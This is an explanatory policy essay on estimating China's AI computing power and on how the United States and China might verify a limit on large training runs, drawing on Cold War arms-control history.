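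The official total of 1,882 exaflops seems believable. An H100 performs about 0.99 quadrillion 16-bit calculations a second at its peak, so the total is roughly equivalent to 1.9 million H100s, close to Zakaria's separate estimate of about 1.8 million inside China. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the total at the end of 2025 at 1,590 exaflops, or about 1.6 million H100s. Similarly, the CIA found in 1960 that Khrushchev had given a substantially correct figure for his troops. But the agreement between the Chinese figures and Zakaria's estimate confirms at most the total, because a single figure for speed cannot show which chips China has, who owns them or whether they are switched on.

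### Counting China's chips from outside

Zakaria counted chips by how China obtained them and converted them into H100-equivalents using peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The measure leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. By this measure Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, is much weaker than an H100, but Zakaria thinks it is arguably better at running models.

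| Source of China's compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, which would make sense only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million would be more reasonable. A colleague of Zakaria's also estimated about 2.8 million, based on how much compute Chinese companies would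 need to train and run their models.

Smuggling is harder to measure because an unknown share of it goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, and reaches almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its central guess is that 25 per cent of the smuggling had been detected, though the share could be as low as 10 per cent or as high as 80. It makes a second estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and the amount each one sold. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute inside China would have been smuggled.

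A single case can change such estimates considerably. Zakaria's figure for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. The missing chips may not all have gone to China.

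Chinese customs figures provide some of the evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smugglers hiding servers that contain restricted chips from Malaysian officials but declaring them on arrival in China, where selling the chips is legal. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These were worth only $13.4 million in total, but the group said the true volume was almost certainly larger.

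Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's total. They are mostly in South-East Asia, and Chinese companies use them over the internet. Satellite images can show the buildings that house the chips, but not who is using them. These chips would also complicate a treaty, because each government could plausibly say that the other should count them.

Estimates of production are less uncertain, at least about which country is ahead. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites forecasts that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and that Huawei, China's largest producer, will make the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. The high forecast for Huawei is more than twice the low one, but still only about 2 per cent of American production.

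### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Satellites can also reveal a good deal about individual Chinese sites. Huawei's Horinger data centre, near Hohhot, began operating in June 2025. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI judged that a building was working when photographs showed coloured streaks on its cooling fans, which indicated that the blades were turning. At another building, it also noted cars parked at the front. It used a local government notice about a completed inspection to help estimate when the next building would open.

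Analysts estimated in November 2026 that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. This was 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch AI considers the largest in the world. The analysts could not see inside the buildings, so the accuracy of their estimate depends on a published report that about 76 per cent of the server racks in the area were in use.

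Chinese officials and companies publish other useful documents. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes how Bloomberg reporters used investment papers, tenders and filings to identify plans for 39 data centres with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, including 80,500 at one site in Xinjiang. Americans in the 1950s could not read Soviet tenders for missile bases. However, the Chinese plans do not prove that anyone managed to buy the chips.

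Many sites remain unknown. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes a dataset that captures only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as minimums and leaves planned Chinese sites out of its comparison. Outside attention may be making the problem worse. After reports that Chinese organisations had become less open because American think tanks were writing about them, Epoch AI concealed the names of Chinese sites and rounded their figures in its 2025 dataset, though not in its later directory of data centres. Perry described a similar difficulty with satellites in 1977. Governments risked losing a source if they revealed what it had shown them.

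### Open Chinese models and closed American laboratories

The Cold War comparison is weakest for the models themselves. The best models with published weights are Chinese. Anyone can download them, test them and examine their internals, and their developers often explain how they built them. The strongest American models are some months ahead, but their developers keep the weights secret, and the leading companies have still stronger models that they have not released. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size or training compute.

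A Chinese paper can tell outsiders a surprising amount about a training run. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and that the model used 37 billion weights for each token. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so the total was about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

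DeepSeek also reported 2.79 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips. Dividing the total number of calculations by that time gives about 330 trillion calculations a second for each chip, a third of its peak 16-bit speed. That rate is plausible, so the two figures are consistent.

The figures on DeepSeek's training all came from the company, and they left out its earlier research and experiments. An American analyst can download a model's published weights, but they do not show which chips produced it, how much data the developer used, or whether the developer trained a second model in secret. Some of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's computing resources comes from a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses the transcript. It also considers whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a very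 large model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as Meituan claimed.

American suppliers also gave Washington a kind of information it never had about Soviet weapons. For years China bought most of its AI chips from American companies, whose accounts and export records revealed much of what China had. That source is now shrinking. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, and Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. Export controls may have slowed China's purchases, but they have also shifted more of them to smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which Americans find harder to count.

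Which country is more open therefore depends on whether the subject is chips or models. The Chinese can learn more about American chips than Americans know about Chinese ones, but Americans can learn more about Chinese models than the Chinese know about the best American ones. A treaty on compute would depend more on the chips than on the models.

### What talks might reveal

Some former American officials see talks with China as another source of information. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety. That July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that former officials thought even dialogue for its own sake would help American security. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including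 what had succeeded and what had failed.

Talks would probably reveal less than inspections, because officials on both sides could choose what to say. American officials might still learn things that satellites cannot photograph, such as which risks Chinese officials take seriously and who in Beijing makes decisions about them. American diplomats learned something similar in the SALT talks, when a Soviet general asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues. Chinese officials would learn from the Americans too, and they might gain most from hints about American companies' unreleased models.

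Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Soviet officials had feared that inspections would be used for this purpose. Her remarks appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, where the Chinese officials who would take part in the talks could read them.

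## Compute verification proposals and US–China talks, 2023–2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. None of their announced outcomes limited compute or provided for verification. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to check a limit on AI training, and several have used the Cold War record to judge whether such checks would work.

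### What the governments agreed

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold new AI talks. The Chinese government announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while the US government at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue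 on AI* (2026). Finance and trade officials therefore led the AI talks, whereas both delegations to the SALT talks had included generals.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold the next round of talks in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

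On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

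Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Xinhua account does not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

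It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his remarks afterwards nor the Xinhua account describes a separate session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) treats these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. She does not regard them as arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and come without verification or enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar step in September 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement limited no weapons, but SALT I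 followed eight months later. However, the two governments were already negotiating limits when they signed it, and Washington and Beijing have not announced negotiations to limit compute.

### What each side has said it wants

Chinese officials have supported cooperation on AI safety in general terms. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Lonergan quotes the Chinese account of the September summit, according to which the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". She also cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" from military AI, and notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. An essay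 on the website of CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that both governments "need to move quickly" and that leading AI developers in both countries are converging on the importance of safety.

This language commits Beijing to very little, and China's record on nuclear arms control gives reason for caution. China has never published how many nuclear warheads it has, and its officials have long argued that a country should be open about its intentions before its numbers. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. However, China does publish a national total for AI computing power, which the United States does not.

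American officials have put more emphasis on staying ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The American rule restricting remote Chinese use of advanced chips took effect on the day of the summit.

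### Advance declaration of large training runs

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes a hypothetical agreement specific enough to test. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. Developers could carry out such a run only if they declared it and accepted monitoring. The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was about to train, so that neither had to prepare for the worst. It would set no cap, and Daley acknowledges that this makes it a weaker bargain.

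Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. They fear that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They make verification a key part of the plan because the parties would not trust each other.

The United States briefly had a domestic version of Daley's rule. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The figure is still useful for seeing what a threshold would involve. An H100 chip running at a third of its peak speed, about the rate DeepSeek achieved with similar chips, performs 3.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ would therefore take

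10²⁶ / (3.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.0 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 3.5 million days of work by a single chip. The table shows how long the run would take on clusters of different sizes. It assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

| H100 chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ calculations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 351 | 14 megawatts |
| 50,000 | 70 | 70 megawatts |
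| 250,000 | 14 | 350 megawatts |

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, could complete such a run in 43 days.

### How the two sides would check

Under Daley's scheme, each country would pass laws requiring AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records of how they used their chips. A technical body run by both governments would receive limited reports and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the reports did not match, the body could ask to visit. The two countries would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

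An inventory would list every covered chip and its location. Random checks could then work far better than the inspection quotas in the test ban talks, because a large training run needs so many chips. Suppose that China declared 1.8 million H100s and secretly used 50,000 of them for a prohibited run. If inspectors examined 100 chips at random, and each chip kept a reliable record of its work, the chance of finding at least one of the 50,000 would be

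1 − (1 − 50,000/1,800,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%.

But if the 50,000 chips were missing from the inventory, the chance would be zero. The inspectors would then need other ways to find the data centre.

Satellites and power records could help find large data centres, since a site drawing 70 megawatts needs a substation and large cooling equipment, which are hard to hide. But many factories use as much electricity, and analysts who recognise a data centre still cannot tell from outside whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Traffic between the chips would be better evidence, because chips that train a model together exchange data almost constantly. Monitors would need equipment inside the building to measure this traffic.

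In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips had been used for. From time to time, each chip would store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, a short code that changes if the weights are altered but can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would also keep a record of the training, including the data, the program and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and compare them with this record. They could then repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it produced the recorded weights. If the developer had secretly trained a second model, the fingerprints from that model would match nothing in the record.

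With cryptographic attestation, a chip would use a built-in secret key to sign a statement about which program it ran or how many calculations it performed. Anyone could check the signature without learning the key. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove a claim such as "this run stayed below the threshold" without revealing the numbers behind it. Such a proof would cover only the computation the developer submitted, so it could not show that the developer had no other chips.

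If doubts remained, inspectors could visit under managed access, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with unrelated equipment covered. They could compare chip serial numbers with the inventory, look for undeclared network cables and check the monitoring devices for tampering, all without reading the model's weights.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND Corporation report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists six ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues warned that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology. The methods that rely on people would probably share the weakness of the citizen reporting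 schemes of the 1950s, because an engineer could take a story to a newspaper much more safely in California than in Beijing.

### Limiting what is already visible

SALT I worked because negotiators limited silos, which satellites could already count. Training compute has some of the same advantages. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and it produces evidence before the developer has finished the model. Daley therefore considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term.

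It is easier to find a large computing cluster than to tell what it is used for. Daley cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare fixed missiles with biological technology. A missile silo resembles little else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places a large cluster between the two because it is a conspicuous industrial site, but its chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces.

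The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), objects to the whole approach. It calls AI a general-purpose capability, unlike a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, and says the real competition is over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. It says the AI plans that both governments published in July 2025 make the "category error" of treating AI like such weapons. That is an odd reading of the American plan, which was about winning a race and proposed no cap. The objection is also weaker against Daley's agreement, which would count only one of these inputs and let both countries use as much of it as they liked.

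Advances in software are a more serious difficulty. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. A cluster of 50,000 chips could train it in nine days instead of 70, and the run would fall well below the threshold. INF inspectors did not have this problem because the size of the SS-20 missile did not change. Negotiators could lower the computing threshold each year, but the agreement would then cover more and more ordinary commercial work.

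Daley points out that developers can also give a finished model new abilities without another training run by letting it do more computation when it answers a question. He presents training compute as a warning sign that will need replacing as the technology changes.

### Instruments that reveal one fact

The scanner at Votkinsk showed American inspectors the length of a missile's second stage and almost nothing else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls filterability. Monitors would receive only what they needed to judge compliance, and the inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it "remains conjecture" whether this can work for large clusters against a hostile state.

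He says the underlying difficulty is that "the signal and the secret travel together", a version of the transparency-security tradeoff. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. These facts also reveal how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

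Daley also warns that better monitoring can help a rival spy. A series of compute totals, each harmless on its own, could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. If a rival combined them with power use, satellite photographs and job advertisements, it might work out when the next model was due. AI systems are good at this kind of analysis, and the rival could store the data until better systems were available. The Soviet Union could see exactly what CargoScan recorded and judge the harm from it, but a government that released compute records would have to guess what its rival might learn from them years later.

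The two countries would also have to trust the equipment used for verification. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over whether its H20 chip had hidden features for tracking or disabling it, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would be unlikely to rely on security features designed by an American company, and Washington would have similar doubts about Huawei's. Separate devices that both sides designed and took apart together might be more acceptable. Even then the disputes could be long, as they were at Votkinsk, where American and Soviet officials argued for twenty months before the scanner came into use.

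### Disputes over the starting figures

The Vienna troop talks failed partly because East and West could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. A chip inventory would start from even less certain figures. The gap between Zakaria's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is 23 times the 50,000 chips in the earlier example. If China declared a total near the low estimate, American analysts could not tell whether it was accurate or hid enough chips for many secret runs.

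Smuggled chips would also create a legal problem. Selling them is legal in China, but the companies that own them would hesitate to report serial numbers that could lead American prosecutors to their suppliers. Negotiators might have to promise that nobody would use the inventory to enforce export controls, which Congress would probably dislike. The two governments would also have to agree on which of them should count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

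China might fear an accurate inventory more than a disputed one. It has much less compute than the United States, and a full list would show American officials which sites mattered most, which they could use to plan sanctions, cyberattacks or, in a war, air strikes. Khrushchev had few missiles and rejected the aerial photography proposed under Open Skies for a similar reason. The fear might ease as China makes more of its own chips and spreads them over more sites. Soviet leaders accepted inspection in the 1980s, when their forces had become too large and too well protected for foreigners to exploit what they saw.

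Daley's agreement would give China earlier notice of American models in return. American companies train most of the largest models, so they would make most of the declarations. Beijing currently learns of these models only after their release.

### Foreign inspectors in American data centres

The United States demanded "anywhere-anytime" inspections in 1984 and retreated three years later, when Soviet acceptance began to look likely. If it demanded access to Chinese data centres, it would again face the question of whether to accept the same inspections at home. Most American data centres belong to private companies, some of which also work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. A Chinese inspector looking for an undeclared training run might come within a few metres of the servers that hold an unreleased model's weights.

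General Dynamics could hide its secret projects under tarpaulins in 1988 because the Soviet inspectors were looking only for large objects. Inspectors cannot tell permitted from prohibited computing by size, so covering the equipment would leave them with nothing to check. Managed access at a data centre would therefore depend heavily on fingerprints, attestations or some other method of checking the chips' work without exposing it.

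Congress has accepted inspections of private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with limits. The 1998 act that carries out the convention requires a warrant if the owner does not consent, and lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If the United States kept that exception in an agreement on computing power, China could reasonably ask for the same one, and each country could then close the sites the other most wanted to see.

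The CIA's 1951 distinction between quantity and quality also applies here. Outsiders already know more about American chips than Chinese ones, and more about Chinese models than American ones. Washington would therefore probably learn more than Beijing from counts of chips, and less from details of training. This gives the United States reason to accept inventories and resist close monitoring of training runs, and China reason to want the opposite.

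### A lead that might last

All of these methods depend on both governments wanting the agreement. Daley limits his argument to a world in which neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead in AI gave a decisive and lasting advantage, the country in front would have no reason to warn its rival. He writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Evangelista explained the failure of the 1955 talks in much the same way.

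Recent statements suggest that this is a real danger. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such beliefs can lead a state to act early against a rival. In the earlier numerical example, A tolerated B's attempts to arm because a newly armed B expected only 6 of the 10 units in dispute from a war. If B expected more than about 7.8, A would do better to act against it at once. American chip controls resemble such early action because they are meant to slow a rival before it catches up.

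The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want Washington to use such pressure, the threat of "throttling" China's AI development, to encourage a deal that binds both countries. They wrote in October 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), they argue that Beijing will reject any deal to pace AI that leaves China permanently in second place. That premise fits the failure of the 1964 freeze, which would have preserved a large American lead in missiles. The threat is risky, because tighter controls would probably make any later chip inventory harder to check.

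### Deciding how much doubt to accept

No set of instruments would remove all doubt, so politicians would have to decide how much they could accept. Daley takes this warning from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and from the 1963 argument over whether to allow three or seven inspections. Scientists can estimate how large a secret run might escape detection, how often monitors would find one and how many false alarms they would raise, but their estimates cannot settle which risk is tolerable. Just as opponents of a test ban pointed to muffled explosions, opponents of a compute agreement could point to a run split among many small data centres and keep demanding more inspection until China refused.

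Daley thinks these problems reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a country to release less information, which makes its rival more doubtful. Politicians in the rival country then demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows. A better instrument might make the cycle worse if it could also reveal more secrets.

Ankit Panda, an expert on nuclear policy, and James McKeon also expect the main obstacles to be political. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), they warn against planning for the worst case, because uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can encourage harmful reactions. They also criticise AI researchers for mixing up two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits. A compute agreement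 could need both, with each government supervising its own companies and then convincing the other that it had done so honestly.

For inspectors, detecting a secret training run early matters as much as being certain of it. Daley notes that a discovery made after the developer had trained and copied the model would come too late to serve as a warning. If the run used 250,000 chips, inspectors would have two weeks to detect it. Daley therefore wants continuous checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or a loss of market access.

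### Testing the methods before a treaty

In his earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the problems of verifying AI agreements to a level they had managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation would include secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and a first, incomplete verification system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will.

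In November 2026, twelve Chinese, American and European researchers discussed how the United States and China could turn broad safety aims into claims that each could check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Their paper for the Safe AI Forum, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Some are less mature than others, and the researchers do not present them as ready for a treaty. They want further work with public authorities and industry to find arrangements that both countries would accept. The paper binds neither government, but its Chinese authors, including the scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, endorsed the view that verification could expand cooperation between the two countries.

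Daley also wants joint testing to begin before governments settle on their positions. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to monitor the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is changing too fast for a programme of that length, so he suggests short cycles of tests, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Engineers would try to cheat the instruments and measure what secrets the instruments leaked. A trusted panel would publish the results without explaining how to copy the most successful evasion methods.

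In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion. The experiments helped the two sides agree on stronger verification for the treaties of 1974 and 1976. Each government chose the explosion and prepared the site, so neither had to open a place it wanted to hide. The United States and China could run a similar experiment at a data centre in each country. Engineers from both countries would train a small model of no military or commercial value and check whether their instruments gave correct readings.
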